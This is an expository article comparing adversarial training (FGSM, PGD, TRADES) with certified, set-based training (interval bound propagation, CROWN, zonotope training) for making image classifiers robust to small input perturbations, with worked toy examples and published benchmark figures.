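# Set-based training compared with adversarial training for neural network robustness

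## Training against attacks and training against sets

Adversarial training and set-based training are two ways to make a neural network robust, meaning that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. Adversarial training searches for harmful changes and trains the network on the worst ones it finds. Set-based training computes a region that contains every output the allowed changes could produce, and trains the network on that region. Robustness matters where an attacker may tamper with the input or where the input comes from noisy sensors, as in a car or an aircraft. Most of the research concerns image classifiers.

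### Adversarial examples

A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, and computes a score, or logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported that a change too small to see could alter the prediction, and introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input with such a change. These inputs often misled other networks too, even ones with a different architecture or different training data.

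Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* why tiny changes to an input can matter so much. Suppose a single unit multiplies each of n input features by a weight and adds up the results. If every feature shifts by ε in the direction that raises the sum, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with the number of features. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 of them, so a change of 0.1 per pixel moves the sum by 78.4 times the average weight size. Deep networks are not linear, but many consist largely of ReLU units, which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. Such networks are linear in pieces, which is linear enough for small changes to add up in a similar way. Goodfellow and colleagues changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, with ε = 0.007, about the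 smallest step that an 8-bit image can record.

An exact claim about robustness must specify which changes to the input are allowed. The perturbation set B(x) contains all the inputs an attacker may choose in place of x. Researchers usually use the ℓ∞ ball, which contains every input whose features each differ from those of x by at most ε. For images, they often write ε as a fraction of 255, the highest brightness value in an 8-bit image, so ε = 8/255 lets each colour value change by up to eight levels. The ball only roughly approximates the set of images that look the same to a person, and the approximation fails when ε is large. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε exceeds 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square.

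### The worst case and its two bounds

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to make the average loss small. The usual loss for classifiers is the cross-entropy, which depends only on the gaps between the correct class's score and the other scores:

L = log(1 + Σ exp(−gapᵢ))

Here gapᵢ is the score of the correct class minus the score of wrong class i, and the sum runs over all wrong classes. The loss is small when the gaps are wide.

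Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the loss at x with the highest loss anywhere in the perturbation set. The idea has a long history in robust optimisation, and for deep networks it became the standard objective:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in B(x) of L(f(x′), y) ]

In this formula, f is the network, y is the correct label and E is the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximization and the trainer solves the outer minimization. If the trainer could bring the whole expression close to zero, almost no allowed change would cause an error.

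Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly during training. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an algorithm for checking ReLU networks, showed that verifying even simple properties of these networks is NP-complete, so every known exact method can take exponential time. The difficulty comes from ReLU units that are on for some inputs in the perturbation set and off for others. With k such units, there are up to 2ᵏ on/off combinations, each with its own linear function. Exact training would have to search through these combinations for every example at every update.

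*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes a toy network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2, and two ReLU units, a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and b = max(−x₁ − x₂, 0). The output is −a − b, and the task is to prove that it always stays above −5. The margin is the output's distance above −5. Each unit can reach 4, but the two are never positive together, so the lowest possible output is −4 and the true worst-case margin is 1. Testing only the point (1, 1) gives a margin of 3, which is too optimistic. Bounding each unit separately gives a range of 0 to 4 for both, which implies that the output could fall to −8, a margin of −3. This is too pessimistic because a and b never reach 4 at the same time.

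The two errors always run in these directions, and the same holds for the loss:

loss at an attack point ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from an enclosure

The left half holds because no point in the set can have a loss above the maximum. The right half needs an enclosure, a set that is quick to compute and must contain every possible output, but may also contain impossible ones. The loss is then computed from the smallest value that each gap could take in the enclosure. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (De Palma, Durand et al., 2024) gives the conditions for this to yield an upper bound: the loss must depend only on differences between scores, and it must rise with the score of every wrong class. Cross-entropy satisfies both.

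Adversarial training minimises the left side of the inequality and set-based training minimises the right, as Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) explain in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. The true worst-case loss can still be high when the loss at attack points is low. A low loss on the enclosure guarantees a low worst-case loss, but if the enclosure is loose, training penalises outputs that the network can never produce, which often reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs.

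"Set-based training" has a narrow and a broad sense. Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024) use it in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification* for their own method, which encloses the outputs in a zonotope (a convex set with a centre and a list of direction vectors) and gives each point of that enclosure its own gradient. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) also uses the name for training with zonotopes. In the broad sense, the term covers every method that trains on an enclosure of the outputs, including methods that keep only the worst case within it. The literature mostly calls this family "certified training". From here on, we use "set-based training" in the broad sense and call the method of Koller, Ladner and Althoff "zonotope training".

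### From one attack step to many

The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues derived by treating the loss as linear around x:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

One computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, keeps only its signs, and moves every feature by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The result is a corner of the ℓ∞ ball. For a linear classifier with two classes, this corner has the highest loss in the ball, but for a deep network, other points in the ball may have a higher loss.

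Goodfellow and colleagues then trained on an equal mixture of the ordinary loss and the loss at the FGSM point. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, the error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate almost unchanged, at 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. Random changes tend to cancel out in a weighted sum, so they rarely come near the worst case.

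These figures come from testing the network with the same attack that produced its training data, which is a weak test. Mądry and colleagues found that, at large ε, networks trained on FGSM examples had no robustness to multi-step attacks. De Palma and colleagues describe a related failure, catastrophic overfitting, in which resistance to FGSM stays high while resistance to multi-step attacks drops to about zero. Starting FGSM from a random point and lengthening its step to 1.25ε prevents this at moderate radii, but larger radii need stronger remedies.

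Mądry and colleagues turned instead to projected gradient descent, or PGD, which takes many small steps:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(xₜ), y)) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection back onto the perturbation set. For an ℓ∞ ball, projecting just means clipping each feature to the interval from ε below its original value to ε above it. PGD training then repeats the following loop:

1. Take a batch of training examples and pick a random starting point in the perturbation set of each.
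2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, move each feature by α in the direction that raises the loss, and clip.
3. Repeat step 2 a fixed number of times. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST with ε = 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used 7 steps of 2 brightness levels with ε = 8 levels.
4. Update the weights by ordinary gradient descent, with the final points in place of the original inputs.

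Step 4 needs some justification, because the attack points change whenever the weights change. Danskin's theorem implies that the gradient at an exact maximiser gives a direction that lowers the maximum, provided the function is continuously differentiable. ReLU networks do not meet that condition, and PGD does not find exact maximisers. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge both points and rely on experiments in which the loss at attack points fell steadily throughout training.

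To test how close PGD comes to the true maximum, the same researchers ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, and they conjectured that a network robust to PGD will withstand any attack that uses only gradients. The clustering is good evidence about what gradient methods can reach, but it does not bound the worst case, and the researchers allow that isolated points with a much higher loss could exist. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, 50.0% under a 7-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack, so a longer run of the same attack lowered the measured robustness. Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation, since every attack step requires another forward and backward pass through the network. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off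 between Robustness and Accuracy*, put it at typically more than ten times the computation of ordinary training.

Zhang and colleagues also proposed the variant of adversarial training that matters most for the comparison with zonotopes. They observed that a classifier can fail under attack in two ways. It may be wrong on the clean input already, or it may be right there but have a decision boundary within reach of the attacker. Their loss, TRADES, has a term for each:

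L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over x′ in B(x) of L(f(x), f(x′))

The clean loss rewards correct answers on unaltered inputs. The penalty measures how far an attack can move the network's output away from its output at x, regardless of the correct label. The training loop resembles that of PGD training, except that the attack searches for inputs that increase the penalty and starts from x plus a tiny amount of random noise. Without the noise, the attack would never leave x, because the penalty is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero.

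The factor 1/λ weights robustness against clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under a 20-step attack rose from 26.53% to 50.64%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%. With a larger network and a factor of 6, they reached 56.61% under attack, compared with 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, though clean accuracy was about two points lower. TRADES estimates its maximum with an attack, so the penalty it computes can be too small. Koller and colleagues present zonotope training as a generalisation of this loss that penalises the size of the whole enclosure instead of the distance to the furthest output that an attack reaches.

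### What a verifier can prove

A verifier takes a finished network, an input and a radius ε, and tries to prove that the correct class keeps the highest score everywhere in the perturbation set. An incomplete verifier computes an enclosure of the possible outputs. If every gap is positive throughout the enclosure, the proof is complete. Otherwise the verifier returns "unknown", because the enclosure may include outputs the network can't produce. On the toy network above, a verifier that bounds each unit separately can prove only that the margin is at least −3, which is inconclusive. Branch and bound splits the problem into pieces, by dividing the input region or by fixing a ReLU unit as on or off, then bounds each piece again and discards those that are safe. If the toy problem is split by the sign of x₁ + x₂, one unit is zero in each half and the other is at most 4, so the margin is at least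 1 and the proof is complete. With enough time, this procedure can decide whether any ReLU network has the property, but the number of pieces can double with each split. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2025 verification competition, combines fast bounds with branch and bound, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) reports that hard cases still often can't be solved within a reasonable computing budget.

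A network may therefore resist every known attack and still be impossible to prove robust in practice. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the points that the attack visits, but nothing in its objective directly keeps the enclosure small. Each nonlinear layer adds approximation error, the errors accumulate through the network, and branch and bound runs out of time. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports results for a CIFAR-10 network trained with ten-step PGD at ε = 2/255. The network classified 73.26% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, but a verifier with up to 600 seconds per image could prove robustness for only 1.2% of the first 500 images. At ε = 8/255 the figures were 41.62% and 0.0%. The unproved images may still be robust, so the true share of robust images at the smaller radius could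 lie almost anywhere between 1% and 73%. For a network of the same architecture whose training loss included an enclosure, the verifier proved robustness for 64.4% of images at that radius, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 70.71%.

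## Interval bounds as a training loss

The simplest enclosure is a box, which gives every neuron one lower and one upper bound. Interval bound propagation (IBP) carries this box through the network one layer at a time. Its bounds are looser than those of other common methods, but Melis and colleagues note that all the leading certified training methods include it in their loss.

### From an input box to a loss

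Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, worked out the form of IBP on which later methods build. They describe each box by a centre μ and a radius r, two vectors with one entry per neuron. At the input, μ is x itself and every entry of r is ε. An affine layer, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b, changes the box as follows:

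μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

Here |W| is the matrix W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. A neuron reaches its highest value when each of its inputs sits at whichever end of its interval raises the sum. That is the upper end for a positive weight and the lower end for a negative one, and in both cases the sum rises by the size of the weight times the radius of the input. For a ReLU, only the two ends of the interval matter, because the function never decreases:

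l′ = max(μ − r, 0) and u′ = max(μ + r, 0)

Each rule gives the exact range of every neuron if the layer's input box is exact. Errors arise when IBP chains the layers together, because a box allows each neuron to take any value in its interval, regardless of the other neurons' values.

A network much like the toy example of Bunel and colleagues shows how IBP can give loose bounds. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden units a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and the output y = 0.5a + 0.5b. The two units are never positive together, so y equals 0.5|x| and its true range is [0, 0.5]. IBP gives both x and −x the interval [−1, 1], so a and b each get [0, 1], with centre 0.5 and radius 0.5. The output's centre and radius are then both 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so IBP returns [0, 1], with an upper bound twice the true maximum. The bound is loose because IBP tracks the range of each unit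 separately and loses their shared dependence on x, which a zonotope keeps.

The error in the bounds carries over to the loss. Suppose there are two classes and the score gap in favour of the correct one is 0.8 − y. The smallest true gap is 0.3, so the classifier is robust, and its worst-case loss is log(1 + exp(−0.3)), or about 0.55. IBP gives a smallest gap of −0.2 and a loss of about 0.80. Training on the IBP loss moves the weights away from a solution that was already robust.

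Gowal and colleagues remove one source of error at the last layer. If the correct class scores h + 1 and a wrong class scores h, with h between 0 and 2, then separate bounds on the two scores allow a gap as low as 1 − 2 = −1. Subtracting the scores first shows that the gap is always 1. They therefore merge the subtraction with the final affine layer and bound the gaps directly:

gapᵢ ≥ cᵢ · μ + dᵢ − |cᵢ| · r

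In this formula, μ and r describe the last hidden layer, cᵢ is the difference between the weights of the correct class and those of wrong class i, and dᵢ is the difference between their biases. The IBP loss is the cross-entropy with these lower bounds in place of the gaps.

Computing the bounds takes about as much computation as two forward passes. On a small MNIST network, Gowal and colleagues measured 1.5 seconds per epoch (one pass through the training data) for ordinary training, 3.5 seconds for IBP training and 8.5 seconds for seven-step PGD training.

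### Making the loss trainable

Training on the full radius from the start tends to diverge or to end in a useless solution. Gowal and colleagues therefore introduced the difficulty gradually. Their loss is a weighted sum:

κ · (clean loss) + (1 − κ) · (IBP loss)

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 1/2 while ε grows from zero to its target. Their ablations showed that the gradual growth of ε was necessary. Training on a larger radius than the one used in testing also helped. Their best MNIST network at ε = 0.1 was trained at ε = 0.2.

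With this schedule, certified accuracy rose from the previous best of 80.68% to 91.95% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, and from 21.78% to 32.04% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. More surprisingly, training had made the usually loose interval bounds nearly exact at these radii. Gowal and colleagues checked the trained networks with an exact solver, allowing ten minutes per image. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, IBP alone certified 91.79% of images, almost as many as the solver. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, IBP certified 31.56% and the solver 32.04%. The gap was wider at 2/255, where IBP certified 44.12% and the solver 50.02%.

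The slow start was expensive, and the most accurate IBP methods of the next two years trained for 2,000 to 3,200 epochs on CIFAR-10. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, traced the problem to two causes. One is the random weights at the start of training. If each neuron has n inputs, an affine layer and the ReLU before it multiply the expected width of the intervals by

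(n/2) · E|W|

where E|W| is the average size of a weight. Under a standard initialisation this factor is √n/4, which comes to about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. Shi and colleagues instead draw the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n, which makes the factor exactly 1. The calculation assumes independent weights distributed symmetrically around zero and no batch normalisation, and it covers only the first moment of training.

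The other cause is that the IBP loss favours dead units. A ReLU whose input has an upper bound below zero outputs zero on the whole perturbation set and adds no width to later intervals. Training can therefore lower the loss by switching units off, but a network with too many dead units loses capacity. Shi and colleagues put batch normalisation, which shifts and rescales a layer's values to a stable mean and variance, after every affine layer. This centres the intervals near zero and keeps more units alive. During the warm-up, while ε grows, they also penalise widening intervals and an imbalance between active and inactive units.

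They tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with 160 epochs and five repeats. Plain IBP without batch normalisation reached a certified accuracy of 30.57%, and full batch normalisation raised it to 32.99%. Adding the new initialisation without the penalties lowered it to 32.37%, but the complete recipe reached 34.42%. The best run certified 34.97% of images, compared with 33.38% for an earlier method that used 2,000 epochs and about twenty times the computing time. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) retuned the main certified training methods under equal conditions for their benchmark, *CTBENCH*, and report that every later IBP-based method in their comparison uses these techniques.

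### Tighter relaxations

IBP encloses the output of a ReLU between two constants. Tighter methods enclose it between sloping lines, which preserve some information about how each neuron depends on the input. The methods differ in how they treat an unstable unit, one whose input v has a lower bound l below zero and an upper bound u above zero.

DiffAI, a 2018 training framework by Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, offered boxes and richer shapes called hybrid zonotopes. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) study one of these hybrid zonotopes under the name hBox in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. hBox tracks affine layers exactly and uses the interval [0, u] only for unstable units, so its bounds are never looser than those of IBP.

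Wong and Kolter turned the search for the worst output into a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints. Every feasible solution of the program's dual gives a valid bound, so they could plug in one good dual solution instead of solving the program. Their relaxation amounts to

λv ≤ ReLU(v) ≤ λ(v − l), with λ = u/(u − l)

According to Jovanović and colleagues, the Wong–Kolter method is equivalent to DeepZ, a standard zonotope relaxation for ReLU networks, so their findings about it are directly relevant to training with zonotopes. The method is also slow. Even with an approximation to speed it up, Gowal and colleagues needed two minutes per epoch on the small MNIST network, compared with 3.5 seconds for IBP.

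CROWN, also known as DeepPoly, has the same upper line but uses whichever lower line, 0 or v, leaves the smaller area. It traces the bounds of every layer back to the input, so its computation grows with the square of the depth. CROWN-IBP reduces this to linear growth by using intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN only for the final bounds. The full CROWN-IBP training method also moves gradually from these bounds to pure IBP bounds while ε grows. A later version bounds the loss directly instead of bounding each score gap, which avoids computation that grows with the number of classes. Kaulen and colleagues describe this as "loss fusion".

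### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Jovanović and colleagues tested whether tighter enclosures, which contain fewer impossible outputs, train better networks. They compared five relaxations on four image datasets. To measure tightness, they used each relaxation to verify the same ordinarily trained MNIST network at many radii, then took the area under the curve of certified accuracy. They then trained new networks with each relaxation and certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. The table gives their results for convolutional networks. For the CROWN-IBP row, they used CROWN-IBP bounds throughout training, without the shift to IBP.

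| Relaxation | Tightness | Loss continuous in the weights | Low sensitivity | Certified, MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Certified, CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Wong–Kolter / DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

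IBP came first in five of the six combinations of dataset and architecture. The exception was a fully connected network on FashionMNIST, a dataset of clothing images, where CROWN-IBP led 41.1% to 40.4%.

A simple theorem from the same paper shows that the fault lies in the training, at least for hBox. If one relaxation is strictly tighter than another, the best certified accuracy that any weights can reach is at least as high with the tighter one, because it certifies everything the looser one does. The theorem applies only where one relaxation is provably tighter, which is true of hBox and IBP but of few other pairs, and it doesn't predict which weights gradient descent will find. On MNIST, hBox could have certified at least 86.8% of the test images with the weights that IBP training found, but training with hBox led to weights that gave only 83.7%.

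Jovanović and colleagues offer two reasons. The first is that the loss from some relaxations jumps when the weights change slightly. Suppose a network has one weight w, input x in [−1, 1] and output ReLU(x + w) + 1. For any w between −1 and 1, the lowest output is 1, and IBP gives exactly that bound. CROWN also gives 1 while w is zero or below, because it uses the lower line 0. As soon as w is positive, it switches to the line x + w, and its lower bound becomes w. At w = 0.1 the bound is therefore 0.1, and the gradient points toward a larger w, even though lowering w to 0 would raise the bound to 1. A large network has many such switches. The hBox loss also jumps, at the points where a unit stops being unstable and an exact expression replaces the interval.

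They prove that the bounds of IBP and of the Wong–Kolter relaxation are continuous in the weights of a ReLU network. Continuity doesn't make a loss easy to minimise, however, and the Wong–Kolter relaxation trained poorly anyway. For this they blame sensitivity. If one shifts the first-layer weights by an amount δ along the gradient, the IBP bounds change as piecewise linear functions of δ. The Wong–Kolter and CROWN bounds involve the fraction λ, which itself depends on the weights, and each further layer combines many such fractions. The result is a ratio of polynomials whose degree can reach

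2 · 3ᴮ · Mᴮ⁺¹

where M is the width of the layers and B is the number of hidden layers minus one. For two hidden layers of 100 units, that is 60,000. This is a worst-case ceiling that ignores the size of the coefficients, so it shows that the loss could have a great many local optima, not that it does.

Most of this evidence is correlational, since the five relaxations differ in more than one property. An MNIST experiment by Jovanović and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of the jumps. They loosened IBP by widening every interval before each ReLU. One version always extended each end by 1. The others extended it by between 0 and 1, which made them tighter, but the amount jumped as the bounds moved. Over four random seeds, the constant version certified 80.0% of images. Tighter bounds helped when jumps were rare, with the version that had the fewest certifying 81.8%, but the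 version with the most certified only 57.0%, with large differences between seeds.

### Smoothing the loss

If jumps and sensitivity are the problem, removing them should let the tighter relaxations outperform the looser ones. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* by replacing the loss at the current weights with its average over random Gaussian changes to those weights. They prove that the averaged loss is continuous and infinitely differentiable, provided the original grows more slowly than exp(|θ|²), and that its local optima are less sharp. If the weights are bounded, the slope of the averaged loss is too. They don't prove that the smoothed loss has its minimum in the right place, and the effect of smoothing depends heavily on the amount of noise. On one small network, a standard deviation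 of 0.00005 removed a bad local minimum of the CROWN loss, while 0.000001 left it in place and 0.0005 flattened the loss almost completely.

Nobody can compute the average exactly, so Balauca and colleagues estimated its gradient in two ways. The more faithful method needs no derivatives. It measures the loss with a random change added to the weights and again with the same change subtracted, then combines many such comparisons into an estimate of the gradient. They trained a three-layer convolutional network with this method, using 256 samples per step, and certified all networks with the same branch-and-bound verifier. The table shows certified accuracy.

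| Setting | IBP, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | IBP, smoothed | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

IBP outperformed CROWN in every row with ordinary gradients, but CROWN outperformed IBP in every row with smoothing. The explanation predicts this reversal, although CROWN's lead at the two larger radii is less than half a point. Smoothed and ordinary training are harder to compare because the smoothed runs started from PGD-trained networks and used a cruder gradient estimate. These differences probably account for much of IBP's drop of three to four points with smoothing. At the larger radii, IBP with ordinary gradients was the best of the four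 combinations.

The second estimate averages ordinary gradients at two randomly shifted copies of the weights. It is up to 40 times faster than the first, but it does not give the true gradient of the smoothed loss when the original loss has jumps. On a five-layer network for CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN with this smoothing certified 54.91% of images, compared with 45.36% for IBP. CROWN without smoothing certified 53.16%, so most of its lead over IBP did not come from smoothing.

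The puzzle is therefore mainly about large radii, the only ones Jovanović and colleagues used in their main comparison. Other work fits this pattern. Gowal and colleagues found that the Wong–Kolter method beat IBP only on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. In the CTBENCH comparison, Mao and colleagues found that CROWN-IBP certified more CIFAR-10 images than IBP at 2/255 (57.11% against 55.99%) but fewer at 8/255 (32.59% against 35.28%). Balauca and colleagues suggest that large radii need the stronger regularisation that intervals impose, which places tighter restrictions on the functions the network can learn. They also acknowledge that jumps, steepness and sensitivity may not be the only causes of the puzzle.

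### What intervals cost the network

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, studied this regularisation by measuring how far IBP bounds are from the best possible box. They define propagation tightness as the radius of the smallest box that contains all true outputs, divided by the radius that IBP computes. A value of 1 means that IBP is exact. For two affine layers without a ReLU between them, the two radii are

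|W₂W₁| ε and |W₂| |W₁| ε

Positive and negative paths through the network can cancel in the first expression but not in the second. Without its ReLUs, the example network above would output 0.5x − 0.5x = 0 for every input, but IBP would still return [−1, 1], so the tightness would be 0.

Their theorems mostly concern such linear networks, and they have verified all the proofs in the proof-checking language Lean. In a two-layer network whose weights are independent draws from zero-mean normal distributions, the ratio of the two expected radii shrinks in proportion to 1/√width and is about 0.056 at width 500. For a network with L layers, the ratio is at most the two-layer value raised to the power L/2 (rounded down), which gives less than 0.0002 for six layers of width 500. Scaling the weights does not change the ratio, since it affects both radii equally. The initialisation of Shi and colleagues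 therefore stops the intervals from growing but does not make them more accurate. The result applies only to untrained networks. Mao and colleagues measured the same trends in untrained ReLU networks.

A second theorem shows that, under strong assumptions, a small gradient step on the perturbation part of the IBP loss does not reduce tightness. The network must be linear, its tightness must be the same for every pair of input and output, and the true radii must respond much less to changes in the weights than the IBP radii do. The theorem does not prove that a full training run increases tightness, even in a linear network. The evidence for ReLU networks is experimental. On a four-layer CIFAR-10 network at 8/255, tightness was 0.007 after PGD training and 0.977 after IBP training. These figures measure tightness in a tiny region around each input, where no ReLU switches on or off. On a small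 MNIST network, this local measure differed from the exact value by about 2% at ε = 0.1, but it can miss errors from units that do switch. In the example network, the local measure equals 1 at x = 0.5, although IBP doubles the range over [−1, 1].

High tightness restricts what a network can compute. In a two-layer linear network, IBP is exact for every input box only if all paths between any given input and output have the same sign. Mao and colleagues show that, in such a network with d inputs, d outputs and no zero weights, only 2d − 1 of the d² overall input–output effects can have freely chosen signs, or 19 of 100 when d is ten. The theorem covers only exact tightness in linear networks, so it gives no estimate of the freedom left at a tightness of 0.98. In practice, the loss of accuracy is large. The seven-layer CIFAR-10 network in CTBENCH reached a clean accuracy of 91.27% with ordinary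 training, 78.71% with PGD training at 8/255 and 48.51% with IBP training at the same radius.

Whether training for tight intervals improves certified accuracy depends on the radius. Mao and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 network at radii from 0.00001 to 0.05. Up to 0.005, the regularisation that produced high tightness reduced both certified and clean accuracy. From 0.01 upwards, it made enough images provable to raise certified accuracy. Of the two standard CIFAR-10 radii, 2/255 (about 0.008) lies near the crossover and 8/255 (about 0.031) lies well above it. COLT, a method that uses attacks and zonotope bounds but no intervals, had a tightness of only 0.009 at 2/255, yet it certified 60.7% of images, compared with 51.3% for IBP on the same architecture. At 8/255, IBP certified 31.0% and COLT 26.7%. A network can be provably robust without tight intervals if the verifier is strong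 enough, which is why mixed losses such as SABR apply IBP to only a small part of the perturbation set.

Network depth and width also affect the results of IBP training. When Mao and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with 3 to 13 layers at a perturbation radius of 2/255, the share of training images that IBP could certify peaked at seven layers and then fell, even though deeper networks should fit the data better. Widening a seven-layer network raised this share steadily up to 16 times the standard width, the largest size they tried. The gains on test images were small. Wider IBP networks had higher certified accuracy in four of five combinations of dataset and radius, mostly by less than half a percentage point, and slightly lower accuracy in the fifth.

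A further theorem suggests why narrow layers hurt. Suppose that the data vary in only k of d input dimensions and that a linear network compresses them to k numbers and then reconstructs them. The network reconstructs every data point exactly, but a box around a point comes out larger. If the k directions are random and d is very large, the radius of the IBP box grows in proportion to k and that of the best possible box in proportion to √k. For k = 100, the radius is multiplied by about 64 with IBP and about 8 with the best possible box. The theorem assumes random directions and linear compression, so it doesn't cover the layers that a trained ReLU network would learn.

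These results concern particular architectures and weights, and they leave open whether some other ReLU network could avoid this drawback. Mao and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Baader, Mirman and Vechev that ReLU networks with IBP-certifiable behaviour can approximate any continuous function arbitrarily closely. The theorem proves that such networks exist, but not that training will produce them. Mao and colleagues also cite a 2022 proof by Mirman and colleagues that IBP cannot precisely capture functions with points of non-invertibility. The two results are compatible because an approximation can be arbitrarily close without being exact.

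## Zonotopes and gradient sets

A zonotope represents how neurons vary together, which an IBP box does not. Koller and colleagues use zonotopes to enclose the outputs during training. Their loss has one term for the position of the enclosure and another for its size, whereas IBP trains on the worst outputs in its box.

### Arithmetic with zonotopes

A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors called generators. Starting from the centre, one may add each generator multiplied by any factor between −1 and 1, and the zonotope contains all the points that this reaches. With the q generators as the columns of a matrix G and the factors in a vector β, this is

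Z = { c + Gβ : every entry of β lies between −1 and 1 }

The ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around an input x is a zonotope with centre x and one generator per feature, equal to ε in that feature and zero elsewhere. Zonotopes can also describe changes that a box cannot. *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models* (Kopetzki and Günnemann, 2020) models a change in lighting with one generator that brightens or darkens all pixels together, plus a very small generator for each pixel.

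*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as a sequence of affine forms with common generators, meaning that each neuron's value is a constant plus a weighted sum of factors shared by all neurons. If one neuron equals β₁ and another equals −β₁, each ranges over [−1, 1], but their sum is always zero. A box would allow the sum to be anything from −2 to 2.

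An affine layer with weights W and bias b turns the zonotope into another zonotope, with no error:

centre Wc + b, generators WG

The range of a single neuron is its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values in its row of G. The smallest value of any weighted sum of neurons, wᵀz, is equally easy to find. As *From Points to Sets* (2026) notes, it is exactly

wᵀc − Σⱼ |wᵀgⱼ|

If w is 1 for the correct class, −1 for a wrong class and 0 elsewhere, this formula gives the smallest gap between the outputs for these two classes, which a verifier has to check.

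Activation functions are harder, because a ReLU can bend a zonotope into a shape that is no longer a zonotope. Koller and colleagues enclose the result one neuron at a time:

1. Read the neuron's lower bound l and upper bound u from the zonotope.
2. Approximate the activation function φ by a line with slope m = (φ(u) − φ(l))/(u − l).
3. Find the smallest and largest values of the error φ(v) − mv for v between l and u.
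4. Multiply the neuron's centre and its row of G by m, and add the midpoint of the two errors to the centre.
5. Add a new generator that is zero for every other neuron and equals half the difference between the two errors for this one.

For a ReLU, it is enough to check the error at l, 0 and u, because the error is linear on either side of zero. A unit that is always on has slope 1 and no error, and a unit that is always off has slope 0 and no error. For an unstable unit, the slope is u/(u − l), and the error runs from 0 at v = 0 to −ul/(u − l) at both ends of the interval. The new generator therefore has size

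e = −ul / (2(u − l))

The table shows these steps for the earlier example, y = 0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x) with x between −1 and 1. Both hidden units have l = −1 and u = 1, so the slope is 0.5, the error ranges from 0 to 0.5, and e is 0.25. Each pair gives the values for the two hidden units.

| Stage | Centre | Generator from x | Error of first ReLU | Error of second ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the ReLUs: x and −x | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | none | none |
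| After the ReLUs: a and b | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0.25, 0) | (0, 0.25) |
| Output: y = 0.5a + 0.5b | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

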